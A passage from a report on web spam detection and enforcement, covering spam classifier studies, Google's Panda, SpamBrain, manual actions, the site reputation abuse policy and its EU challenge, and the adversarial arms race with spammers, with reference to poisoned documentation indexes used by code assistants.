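Each result came from training on nine tenths of the pages and testing on the remaining tenth, repeated until every page had been tested. The training and test pages therefore came from the same month and crawler, so the results measure how well the method recognised spam similar to its training examples. Ntoulas and colleagues expected performance to fall as spammers adapted, and noted that adding common words to a meaningless page could fool one of their tests. They aimed to catch enough spam to make it cost more than genuine content. That can work against someone who needs thousands of pages, but an attacker who needs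 only one page in a documentation index can put far more effort into it.

### Adding links and neighbouring sites

Ntoulas and colleagues' data was private, so others could not repeat the test. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) used a public collection, WEBSPAM-UK2006, with 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 British hosts. Volunteers spent about five minutes on each host they judged. At least two people judged each one, and a third did so if they disagreed. The collection also includes 3,106 hosts on domains for universities, schools, government, police and health services that were labelled normal without inspection. A similar British collection, WEBSPAM-UK2007, followed.

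The content features did much worse on this data. Average word length had separated spam well in the Microsoft sample, but on the British hosts its distribution was almost the same for spam and normal pages. Castillo and colleagues compared classifiers by F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Their classifier scored 0.683, compared with 0.877 for Ntoulas and colleagues, who used much the same features and also used bagging. Castillo and colleagues concluded that the text of this spam looked much more like normal text. The studies also differed in that one classified pages and the other whole hosts, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a reported detection rate will hold on a new collection.

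Content features alone caught 64.9% of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the normal ones. Link features alone caught 79.4% but wrongly flagged 9.0%. Using both caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 5.7%, so adding content to links removed more than a third of the false alarms while catching almost as many spam hosts.

The researchers then used the fact that spam hosts cluster together. Most spam hosts received links mainly from other spam hosts, while more than 75% of normal hosts got under a fifth of their links from spam. The method that worked best, stacked graphical learning, classifies every host once, averages the predicted spam scores of the hosts linked to each one, and trains the classifier again with that average as an extra feature. If a host's three neighbours scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, its new feature would be 0.6. Because these scores are predictions, nobody has to label the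 neighbours by hand.

One round raised detection to 85.2% with 6.1% of normal hosts flagged, and a second raised it to 88.4% with 6.3% flagged. After the second round, the F-measure was 0.763, which implies a precision of about 67%. Castillo and colleagues point out that a search engine could trade some detection for fewer false alarms by changing the penalty for each kind of mistake during training.

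### Filtering a whole research collection

These studies counted how many spam pages or hosts a classifier caught. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, instead measured how filtering changed search results. They gave a spam score to all 503,903,810 English pages in ClueWeb09, a research crawl of about a billion pages from early 2009. At that scale, their work is the closest early case of filtering an entire index before anyone searches it.

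Spam had already damaged research on the collection. At TREC 2009, an evaluation of search methods run by the US standards agency NIST, groups that searched the full English collection averaged 2.5 relevant pages in their first ten results. Groups that searched a subset of about 50 million pages averaged 3.8, although larger collections normally give better results. When Cormack and colleagues sampled the top results for 67 test queries of their own, 612 of the 756 pages (81%) were spam. They counted any junk page unlikely to be relevant to a query that might retrieve it as spam, so they did not have to guess the author's intentions.

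Their filter was very simple. It ignored links and page structure and recorded only which sequences of four bytes (roughly, four characters) occurred in the first 35,000 bytes of a page. "xyzzy", for instance, contains "xyzz" and "yzzy". Each sequence had a weight, and a page's score was the sum of the weights of the sequences in it. The score estimates log(Pr[spam]/Pr[not spam]). The program learned the weights from labelled pages with the rule

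new weight = old weight + 0.002 × (label − p),

where the label is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of spam that the filter had just predicted. If the filter gives a spam page a probability of 0.3, the weight of every sequence on that page rises by 0.0014. Scoring all the English pages took about 48 hours on one ordinary PC.

The researchers trained three versions on different examples:

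- pages from 767 spam hosts and 7,474 normal hosts in WEBSPAM-UK2006
- the 756 pages they had judged themselves, which took 2 hours and 20 minutes
- examples that nobody had checked, in which they labelled the top ten results for each of 1,000 popular queries as spam and 10,000 pages listed in the Open Directory as good

The unchecked set was based on the assumption that spammers chase popular queries, so nearly everything a naive search returned for those queries would be spam. A fourth score averaged the other three. The scores were tested on pages from different queries, judged by a different member of the team. For the full collection, the unchecked version had an AUROC of 0.88, the British version 0.94, and the average 0.95.

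To test the effect on retrieval, the researchers removed the pages with the worst scores from the results that groups had submitted to TREC, and estimated the share of relevant pages in the new top ten. Some newly promoted pages had no human relevance judgement, so the researchers used four methods of estimation, which all led to the same conclusion. These are some of the results for the full collection:

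| Submitted system | No filter | Worst 50% of pages removed | Worst 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own simple word-matching system | 0.084 | 0.421 | 0.442 |
| The best system before filtering | 0.410 | 0.490 | 0.494 |
| A system already using Yahoo's spam labels | 0.404 | 0.482 | 0.420 |
| A system returning only Wikipedia pages | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.340 |

Filtering out spam improved nearly every system's score and raised the worst system's above the best unfiltered score. Removing pages at random did not produce this improvement. Before filtering, systems' scores differed mostly because some let in more spam than others, and a system's unfiltered score did little to predict its score after filtering removed 70% of the collection. On the smaller subset, removing 50% worked best, and some systems scored lower when filtering removed more.

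The researchers also tried moving suspicious pages down the list instead of deleting them. For each position in the ranking, they chose a spam threshold using 49 of the 50 TREC queries, then tested it on the remaining one. On average, the share of relevant pages in the first 30 results rose from 0.257 to 0.395, and in the first 300 from 0.297 to 0.358.

A documentation index could copy most of this with little effort, but the benefit may not carry over. Discarding 70% of the web is tolerable when many pages answer the same query, but a small software library may have only one manual, and a filter that removes it leaves nothing for the assistant to retrieve. The filter's benefit was also measured by whether TREC assessors judged pages relevant to the query, and a poisoned manual on the right subject could pass that test. Finally, the spammers of 2009 had not written their pages to get past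 this filter, since Cormack and colleagues published its code and scores only after the crawl.

### Panda and site quality

In February 2011 Google launched Panda, a change aimed at low-quality sites, including those that copied others or added little of use. Many of its targets were content farms, which published large numbers of cheap articles on popular search topics. These were hard to treat as spam because the articles were usually readable and on the subject of the query. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States, where it started.

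Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, two of Google's senior search engineers, described the method to *Wired* that March. Google asked outside raters questions such as whether they would give a site their credit card details or give their children medicine it prescribed. Engineers looked for measurable signals that reproduced the raters' judgements and built a classifier from them. Like the academic filters, Panda began with human labels, but its labels recorded how much people trusted a site.

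Two months later Singhal published a list of questions for site owners, including whether an expert had written an article and whether the site had many overlapping articles on the same topic. He also warned that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest. A documentation host with thousands of unrelated projects would be a difficult case for such a rule, since one careless project could lower the ranking of all the others. Google later made Panda part of its main ranking system.

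### SpamBrain and the policy on mass-produced pages

Google has used SpamBrain, the AI system it also uses against link spam, since 2018 but first described it publicly in 2022. Google reported that SpamBrain caught nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, though, as with the link-spam count, the rise may partly reflect growth in spam. Google claims that searches are 99% spam-free, but it has not published the system's features, training data or error rates.

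In March 2024 Google replaced a rule against automatically generated spam with one against "scaled content abuse", explaining that it had become harder to tell whether automation alone had produced a page. The new policy prohibits making many pages of little or no value to users, mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people, software or both write them. Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages without adding value, and stitching together text from other pages, as the German operator had done two decades earlier.

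The policy's focus on scale and lack of value is sensible for documentation. Programs have long generated reference manuals from source code, and developers now write many guides with AI help, so a detector of machine-written text would flag much useful material. However, a poisoned manual page may be neither mass-produced nor lacking in value. It would still break Google's general rule against manipulation, but a reviewer would need other evidence to recognise it.

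Google discloses its rules, the dates of notable updates, some aggregate counts, and the handbook its human quality raters use. It withholds its classifiers' signals, weights and thresholds, for the same reason it kept Penguin's signals secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often the classifiers are wrong about a particular kind of site, such as software documentation.

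## How do manual penalties work, and who can contest them?

A manual action is a penalty that a person at Google decides to impose on a site. The owner gets a notice describing the problem and has the right to ask for a second review. When one of Google's classifiers lowers a site's ranking instead, the owner gets no message and has no formal appeal. Outsiders have challenged manual actions more effectively than any other part of Google's spam enforcement, because owners know when they have received one.

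### From review to reinstatement

Google (2020) said that most manual actions come from internal teams who look for spam as part of their regular work, and that a small fraction comes from users' reports. Automated systems also refer some sites to human reviewers. Under the site reputation policy, for example, a reviewer examines a site after Google detects that part of it may break the rule.

The reviewer decides whether the pages violate one of Google's published spam policies. A help page, Google's *Manual actions report*, lists the possible findings and the repair that Google expects for each. These are some of them:

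| Finding | What the reviewer has seen | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural links to the site | Bought or otherwise manipulative links on other sites | Ask those sites to remove the links, then disavow the ones that remain |
| Unnatural links from the site | Manipulative links to other sites | Remove the links or mark them so that they pass no PageRank |
| Cloaking or sneaky redirects | Google and human visitors get different pages | Compare the two versions and remove the code that causes the difference |
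| Thin content | Copied text, or pages that only funnel visitors elsewhere | Add substantial value for users |
| User-generated spam | Spam in forum posts, comments or user profiles | Delete it and prevent more |
| Spammy free host | Spam on a significant fraction of the sites on a free hosting service | Remove the spammers' accounts |

A manual action can cover a few pages, a section or a whole site. The notice identifies the affected pages by address pattern, such as everything in a site's real-estate directory, although some matching pages may be unaffected. Affected pages rank lower or disappear from the results, and searchers see no sign that a penalty has been applied. If visitors have filled a good site's forum with spam, Google usually penalises only the spam pages. But it may act against an entire free hosting service if spammers have taken over enough of it. Shared documentation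 hosts run the same risk under manual actions as under Panda.

Google sends the notice through Search Console, its free service for site owners. The notice appears in the message centre and in a report on manual actions, which owners can see only if they have registered the site there.

The owner then has to fix the problem on every affected page, because Google won't partially restore a site in return for a partial fix. Google must also be able to load the pages, so the owner can't put them behind a login during the review. In link cases, Google expects a good-faith effort to get the bad links removed, and it may reject a request from an owner who has simply disavowed every incoming link. Someone who buys a penalised site inherits the penalty and has to repair the site before asking Google to lift it.

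Finally, the owner files a reconsideration request, which should explain the exact problem, describe the repairs and document the results. Google says most reviews take several days or weeks, and that link cases can take longer. If the reviewer finds that the site now follows the policies, Google revokes the action. An owner who thinks the penalty was a mistake uses the same form, which suits that case less well because someone who broke no rule has no repairs to document. For most manual actions the process ends here, so only Google reviews its decisions.

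### User reports and automated detection

Anyone can report a page to Google as spam. Google received nearly 230,000 such reports in 2019 and acted on 82% of those it processed, according to its *Webspam Report 2019* (Google, 2020). If Google had processed every report and taken one manual action for each report it acted on, the reports would have led to about 189,000 manual actions. That is equal to about 4% of the number of messages about manual actions that Google sent to site owners that year, which was 4.3 million.

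Google issues few penalties from reports because it reasons that fixing a gap in its automated systems usually achieves much more than penalising one page or site. In July 2020 it therefore announced that it would use reports only to improve its detection algorithms. Thousands of reports together can reveal what kind of spam the systems are missing.

Reviewers' findings can improve detection in the same way. Each one is a page or site with a human label, and Ntoulas et al. and Castillo et al. needed such labels to train their classifiers. A manual action against a site that the automated systems had ranked highly also gives engineers an example of spam those systems missed. Google described its machine-learning systems as working with manual enforcement, but SpamBrain's training data is secret, so outsiders don't know how much it learns from reviewers' decisions.

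Google partly reversed its position on spam reports in April 2026. Under its current guidance, it may use a report to take manual action. If it does, it sends the text of the report verbatim to the site's owner, as Search Engine Land reported. Google says regulations require this. People who feared being identified complained, and within about a week Google announced that it would not process any report containing personal information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New: Google Won't Use Spam Reports With Personally Identifying Information* (2026). A penalised owner can therefore read the accusation without learning who made it. A rival can file a false report, but a reviewer still has to find a violation before Google imposes a penalty.

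### How many penalties Google issues

Google sent 6 million manual-action messages in 2017, 4 million in 2018 and 4.3 million in 2019. The total fell to 2.9 million in 2020, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sent 2.9 Million Manual Webspam Actions In 2020* (2021). Google attributed the fall to its algorithms, which had already dealt with many spam problems. That is plausible, but doing fewer reviews would also have lowered the total. Google does not appear to have published a total for any later year. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* that in October 2026 some search marketers thought manual actions had increased over the previous weeks, but gave no figures.

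These totals count messages, and Google may send more than one about the same site. They also leave out how many owners asked for reconsideration and how many penalties Google withdrew as mistakes, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

Manual review can handle only a small part of web spam. In 2019 Google was discovering more than 25 billion spam pages a day. The 4.3 million messages it sent about manual actions that year come to about 12,000 a day, or one for every two million spam pages. One action can cover a whole site, which narrows the gap, but automated systems still have to handle nearly all of the volume. Reviewers are most useful for cases that automation misses or that depend on judging someone's purpose.

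### BMW and J.C. Penney

In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site, bmw.de, from its index for using doorway pages, which exist to rank for particular searches and then send the visitor somewhere else. Google's crawler received pages full of terms such as the German for "used car", while a person who clicked on the result was sent to an ordinary BMW page with far less text. Matt Cutts, who led Google's web-spam team, announced the removal on his blog. BMW admitted using the pages but denied trying to mislead anyone. It took them down, and Google restored the site within days.

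The American retailer J.C. Penney took much longer to recover. For months, including the 2010 Christmas season, it ranked at or near the top for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For "Samsonite carry on luggage" it ranked above Samsonite. David Segal of *The New York Times* asked a search consultant to investigate, and the consultant found thousands of links to Penney's site on unrelated pages, many of them on abandoned or barely used sites. Penney said it had not authorised the links, and it dismissed its search-marketing firm.

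Segal tracked Penney's average position for 59 search terms. It was 1.3 on 1 February 2011 and 4 on 8 February, by which time Google's algorithms had begun to react. Google started its manual action the following evening. Within two hours, Penney fell from first to 71st for the Samsonite search, and by 10 February its average position was 52. Trade press found Penney back near the top for many searches about 90 days after the penalty.

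BMW could delete its own doorway pages, whereas the links behind Penney's penalty were on other people's sites. That may explain some of the difference in recovery time, although Google could also have chosen to keep a link penalty in place longer. Both companies were famous and their cases were public, so neither case is a good guide to how quickly an ordinary site owner gets a reply.

The Penney case also exposed a weakness in manual enforcement. Google told Segal it had caught the site breaking its rules three times before, most recently in November 2010. It had lowered the site's results each time but had not checked later whether the violations continued. Google imposed the fourth penalty after a newspaper's enquiry.

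### Penalties for borrowing a host's reputation

BMW and J.C. Penney broke rules to promote their own pages. Since 2024, the most disputed manual actions have involved sites that host other companies' pages.

Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain. This helps an established newspaper's new article rank quickly, but it also means a payday lender can pay the newspaper to host a page, which then ranks far better than it would on the lender's own site. Search marketers call this parasite SEO. Methods that assign trust to whole sites, as TrustRank did in its main experiment, have the same weakness, because they give the lender's page the newspaper's score.

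Google banned the practice in March 2024 under the name "site reputation abuse". A site breaks the rule when it publishes outside material mainly to exploit its own standing in search, so a reviewer has to infer the site's purpose. Hosting outside material is not itself a violation, and forums, wire-service reports, freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links are all acceptable.

Some publishers had closer ties to the outside material, such as licensing deals or part ownership of the company that produced it. Google concluded in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the arrangement. From 19 November 2024, the policy applied whether or not the host oversaw the content.

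Google also says that moving the pages to another directory or subdomain of the same domain doesn't solve the problem, and that it may treat the move as an attempt to get around the policy. Moving them to another established site can create the same violation there. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is usually fine, as long as the old addresses don't redirect to it. The owner can also keep the pages online and add a "noindex" tag, which tells search engines not to list them. Even then, the penalty stays until the owner replies to it and explains the change.

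### The European challenge

The policy reduced publishers' income, and four European publishers' associations complained to the European Commission. In April 2025 ENPA, EMMA, EPC and NME, in *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google's "Site Reputation Abuse"* (2025), said that news outlets in France, Germany, Poland, Spain and Italy had suffered sharp drops since Google began enforcing the policy there in January. They objected that it penalised sites for working with outside partners regardless of the quality of the content or the publisher's editorial control over it. They also called the penalties opaque and inconsistent, and said many outlets kept quiet for fear of retaliation. ActMeraki, a German media company, filed its own complaint.

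On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets rules for the largest online platforms. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, identifies two provisions at issue. Article 6(12) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to the search engine for businesses, and Article 6(5) applies that standard to ranking. The Commission was concerned that the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money (quoted in JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). A company that breaches the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% if it repeats the offence.

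Google answered the same day in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*. It argued that both readers and ranking systems think a page comes from a trusted site when it really comes from whoever paid for it. Without the policy, it said, sites that buy their position would displace smaller ones that compete with their own content. It added that site owners could already appeal and that a German court had dismissed a similar claim, finding the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied.

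The next day News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) replied with a close parody of Google's post. It argued that a newspaper that sells a sponsored placement is using its reputation to pay for journalism, and that the deal is legitimate. Google and the publishers thus agreed on the facts of the typical case but disagreed about whether a site's owner may rent out its standing in search.

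The publishers' stronger complaint was that the penalties were hard to escape. Kirkwood cites the head of a British publishers' association, who described a publisher that dropped its outside coupon suppliers and brought the work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy. It still received a manual penalty, and its coupon traffic never recovered. The account is second-hand and the publisher is unnamed. If it is accurate, either the reviewer made a mistake or in-house work wasn't enough to satisfy Google, and the publisher had nowhere outside Google to argue the point. A lawyer for the complainants also accused Google of launching its own coupon services after penalising its rivals.

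In May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes to settle the case, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). On 28 August it announced new rules, effective two days later, in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). For people searching outside the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), a manual action under the policy still lowers the affected section in search results or removes it. For people searching inside the area, a manual action has no effect on results, but Google may separate the section from its host so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Google has also lifted earlier penalties under the policy for results shown in the area.

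Suppose a casino page would rank 30th on its own site but ranks third on a university's. Ranking it separately from the university's site should move it back towards 30th. A manual action could push it lower still or remove it. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the two remedies may often have the same result, and that a page can now rank well in Berlin but be missing from search results in Boston.

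Google's similar change to Penguin protected sites from links planted by rivals. That reason is weaker here, because a newspaper controls what it publishes. But a reviewer could still mistake a legitimate partnership for a rented page, and separation would then do less damage than a penalty. As with Penguin, the milder response is a weaker deterrent. Separation is also slow. Google states that a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a page that needs only a few weeks of prominence could benefit before the change takes hold.

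The August revision also changed what reviewers look for everywhere, including outside Europe. They now ask whether the host has contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the site. They may consider whether:

- its design matches the rest of the site
- its quality is comparable
- someone takes responsibility for it as author or editor
- the same text appears on other sites

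No single factor is decisive. In Google's examples, a coupon section that a publisher curates with a partner and links from its main pages is unlikely to bring a penalty, while an unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace and unreachable from the publication's menus, probably would. Google presents these criteria as a clarification, but they give weight to the host's oversight, which was irrelevant under the 2024 wording. On this point, the publishers won a change that applies worldwide.

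Owners in the area also gained new ways to contest a decision. Google promises to answer their reconsideration requests within a short time and explain its reasoning in more detail. Eligible sites that still disagree can go to mediation, though the announcement doesn't define which sites are eligible. Unlike the ordinary process, mediation involves someone from outside Google. A mediator normally helps the two sides reach an agreement and can't impose one, so this is less than an independent appeal.

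The Commission welcomed what its spokesman called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the new version, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The policy still applies in both regions, with a milder consequence in Europe. Google still argues that too broad a reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank critical of the DMA, agrees, and its *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) predicts that Europeans may see more low-quality pages trading on reputable sites' rankings. Neither Google nor ITIF has published measurements to show this, but researchers could now make them by comparing results for the same searches inside and outside the area.

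### AI answers in Google Search

In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI-written responses in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google broadened "ranking content highly", in its definition of spam, to "featuring content prominently". Schwartz quotes both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* and warns that some of the advice now sold on how to get cited by AI search engines may violate the policies.

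The wording matters because an AI answer can draw on a page that doesn't rank near the top of the ordinary results. Under the old text, the page's author could argue that it was not spam because it had not ranked highly. A reviewer can now act on such a page, and its owner can request reconsideration as in any other case. But the evidence may be harder to read than in a list of results, where a reviewer can see which page has gained an undeserved position. An AI answer blends several sources, so the reviewer may have to work out which one supplied the misleading part.

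## How well have search engines' defences held up as spammers adapt?

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from tests on spam written by people who had not seen the detector. Once a search engine starts using a detector, spammers can rewrite their pages to pass it, so its value depends on how much spam it still catches after they adapt.

### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They worked with email but named web search as a field with the same arms race. The adversary starts with a spam message x and can change its features, such as the words it contains. Each change has a cost. Let W(x, x′) be the total cost of turning x into x′, and ΔU the adversary's gain from getting a message past the classifier. The adversary finds the cheapest x′ that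 passes and sends it if

W(x, x′) < ΔU.

Otherwise the adversary sends x unchanged, and the classifier catches it.

Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, which was then the standard classifier for email. It scores each word by ln(P(word | spam)/P(word | honest)), adds up the scores, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message is 4 points over the threshold, and the spammer can add words typical of honest mail that lower the total by 0.5 each. Adding eight of them gets the message through. If each word costs the spammer 1 and success is worth 20, the total cost is 8 and the spammer adds the words. If each word costs 3, the total is 24 and the spammer gives up.

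The plain classifier missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in a collection that also contained 2,412 honest messages. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms.

The researchers then let the classifier respond. Instead of the ordinary probability that a spammer would write x′, it used

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

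where the sum runs over every original message x that the adversary would send as x′. An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if likely spam is only a cheap edit away from it. This classifier missed 93 spam messages after the adversary had added words and 164 after the synonym swaps. It wrongly flagged no honest messages in the first case and one in the second, compared with two for the plain classifier.

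Those results assume that each side knew the other's costs and that the adversary knew every word score. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic, but showed that an attacker doesn't need it because efficient algorithms can learn enough about a simple classifier to get past it. Google's secrecy about its signals therefore probably slows spammers down without stopping them.

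Dalvi and colleagues let a spam classifier and an adversary take turns adapting to each other, and the two never settled into fixed strategies. The adversary stuffed spam with words that looked honest, and the classifier came to treat those words as signs of spam. When the adversary dropped them, they began to look honest again, and the adversary went back to them. The classifier's performance alternated between two levels. If web spam works the same way, each search engine update should help for a while and then become less effective, and old tricks should return.

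The model also predicts that a defence will last if getting past it costs more than a successful page earns. Words on a spammer's own page cost almost nothing to change, and links from other people's sites cost more. The most expensive thing to change is whatever the scheme depends on. Dalvi and colleagues note, for example, that a spammer won't edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product. But spammers can lower these costs by hacking an established site, which gives them its links and reputation without having to earn them.

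### Measuring from the searcher's side

Outsiders can't inspect Google's filters, but they can run the searches that spammers target and count the spam in the results. Three research groups have done this for long enough to see both spammers and search engines react.

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, studied shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014 they sent Google 100 search terms a day for each of 16 brands or product types and examined the top 100 results. Their software visited pages both as a search engine's crawler and as a person, to catch cloaking. It found 2.7 million poisoned results leading to 7,484 shops, and the researchers traced more than half of these results to 52 campaigns. A hand check of 1,800 results found that the software had raised no false alarms and missed 21 poisoned results. In the five worst-hit categories,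 between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at the peak.

They also estimated sales. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so two test orders placed a week apart showed roughly how many other customers had started an order in between.

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, followed 218 drug-related queries on Google from April 2010 to September 2013. Attackers hacked well-ranked sites, such as university pages, and made them redirect searchers to unlicensed pharmacies. The share of results that redirected this way rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then fell. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of results. Only 26 of the queries clearly sought an illegal supply, and redirects were the most common kind of result even for queries about side effects and similar questions.

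Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They repeated this roughly every two weeks for most of the year to September 2023. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. These links give people a reason to produce spam, though they are not spam themselves. They appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage and 42% of those from Bing, but on only about 2% of pages in a large general crawl. The researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand and judged 9% of Startpage's, 23% of Bing's and 31% of DuckDuckGo's to be outright spam.

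The researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with the BM25 keyword formula. Only one of the 30 sites that appeared most often in its results was spam. Google has far better spam defences than a keyword formula, so the most likely reason is that spammers don't write pages for ChatNoir, although its smaller collection may also contain fewer reviews. A new documentation index could also look clean because nobody is targeting it, so its operator would learn little from that about how well it would withstand an attack.

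### Late penalties and quick replacements

Search engines, brand owners and site owners all acted against the campaigns, usually weeks after the spam had begun to work.

| Measure | How much it reached | Typical delay | Attackers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "hacked" warning beside a result | 2.5% of poisoned results | 13 to 32 days | Most campaigns continued |
| Court-ordered seizure of a shop's domain | 3.9% of shops | 48 to 68 days | Nearly two thirds of the seized shops had a replacement, on average within 7 to 15 days |
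| Clean-up of hacked sites, or their removal from results | Most hacked sites eventually | Half within 19 days, 8% over a year | Attackers hacked more sites |

The top two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the last from Leontiadis and colleagues.

Domain seizures show why delay favours the attacker. A new domain costs a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one can cost 50 to 100 times as much. Brand owners therefore waited until they had many cases, then seized hundreds or thousands of domains at once. One campaign pointed its hacked pages to a new shop within 24 hours of losing the old one. Another had already moved its customers to a second domain before a brand owner seized the first. In the terms of the 2004 model, the attacker's cost of adapting (W) was tiny compared with the gain from evading detection (ΔU).

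Faster clean-up did not reduce the number of active hacked sites either. The median time before a hacked site stopped redirecting or dropped out of the results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by 2013, but over much the same period the number of hacked sites rose from about one per 100 search results to nearly four. If each site lasts half as long but there are four times as many, twice as many are active at any moment. The share of redirecting results did roughly double between late 2010 and late 2012.

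Changes to Google's ranking produced the rise and fall that the repeated game predicts. In the month after Google launched Panda in February 2011, the share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points. By June the share was 15.5 points higher than in April. Panda targeted low-quality sites, so it was poorly suited to an attack that used hacked university sites, which have good reputations.

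Between October 2011 and March 2012 Google also stopped telling websites what a visitor had searched for. The attackers' software relied on that information to decide whom to redirect, yet the share of redirects rose by another 9.9 percentage points. Google had announced the change well in advance to give legitimate sites time to prepare, which gave the attackers time as well.

Redirects declined in 2013, after the main browsers began encrypting searches by default, which hid the search terms from most sites. Leontiadis and colleagues think the encryption is a plausible cause but don't claim to have shown it. As redirects declined, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common. Some attackers had switched to redirects that the researchers' crawler couldn't see, but too few to explain the whole decline.

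Pressure on search results may have shut down one business, a large counterfeit campaign that Wang and colleagues call KEY. Its presence in search results collapsed in mid-December 2013. Its orders fell soon afterwards, and its shops stopped processing payments. Google had pushed most of its pages out of the top 100 and put warnings on half of the rest, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the campaign had simply stopped promoting itself.

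A smaller demotion may not reduce a campaign's orders. During most of March 2014, another campaign had almost no pages in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. A code assistant that searched once and read only the top ten results would have seen almost none of those pages.

By 2022 Google's updates were working better, but their effects still faded. Bevendorff and colleagues found that spam review sites usually vanished soon after an update, often within two weeks, but pages with many affiliate links then gradually returned until the next update. Google's results ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Between February and August 2023, Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most heavily monetised pages by almost 70%. Over the same year, the vocabulary of pages in all three engines became more repetitive, which the researchers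 take as a sign of falling quality.

Many of the spam sites had started as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass-produced product lists. Some had probably changed owners or been hijacked. A reviewer who approved such a site in its first months would have been right at the time.

### Damage to legitimate sites

Most of the pages that led shoppers to counterfeit shops were on hacked sites owned by innocent people. Brand owners could be liable for seizing such a site, so they usually went after the shops instead. Google usually attached its warnings only to a site's home page, but often the home page was clean and the poisoned pages were deeper in the site. Wang and colleagues calculated that warnings on every result from the affected sites would have covered 49% more poisoned results. That would also have put warnings on more clean pages.

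Two Google ranking updates in August and September 2022 removed several spam sites entirely, but they also took rankings away from every major site in the product-review results, including reputable ones.

Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as spam. Bevendorff and colleagues had two researchers independently sort the frequent sites into seven categories, and their labels matched 76% of the time. They disagreed in seven cases over whether a site was a magazine or a content farm, and in five over whether it was a content farm or spam. They resolved each of these cases in the site's favour. A classifier trained on such labels will penalise some magazines or miss some spam.

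None of these studies could measure Google's false-positive rate, because search results don't reveal which legitimate pages Google has demoted as spam.

### What "99% spam-free" measures

Google's own figure is far more reassuring. In its report on 2022, Google wrote that SpamBrain had kept more than 99% of visits from Search free of spam. That figure counts only the results people clicked on, while the researchers counted results whether or not anyone clicked on them. Spam in 40th place, or spam that a searcher recognises and skips, hardly affects a count of visits.

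The average also covers all searches, most of which are of little interest to spammers. In an invented example of a million visits, 5,000 come from queries that spammers target heavily. If 40% of those visits and 0.2% of the other 995,000 lead to spam, there are 2,000 and 1,990 bad visits respectively, or 3,990 in total. That leaves 99.6% of all visits spam-free, yet someone who types one of the targeted queries has a 40% chance of landing on spam.

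Google's claim and the independent studies can therefore both be true. The claim is too coarse to show a trend, because "more than 99%" would still be true if the share of spam visits tripled from 0.3% to 0.9%. Google also did not explain how it counted spam that its own systems missed.

For poisoned documentation, the rate on targeted queries is what matters. Someone who plants a page about one library needs to win only the questions developers ask about that library, and these are such a small share of all searches that winning every one would not move Google's average.

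### The record in 2026

The most recent of the three studies ended in September 2023. Google has kept updating its defences since then, including four named spam updates in 2026. Such frequent updates could mean that the gains from each one still fade, or that Google has become faster at improving its filters. Repeating the 2022–23 measurements around each update would help to distinguish the two explanations.

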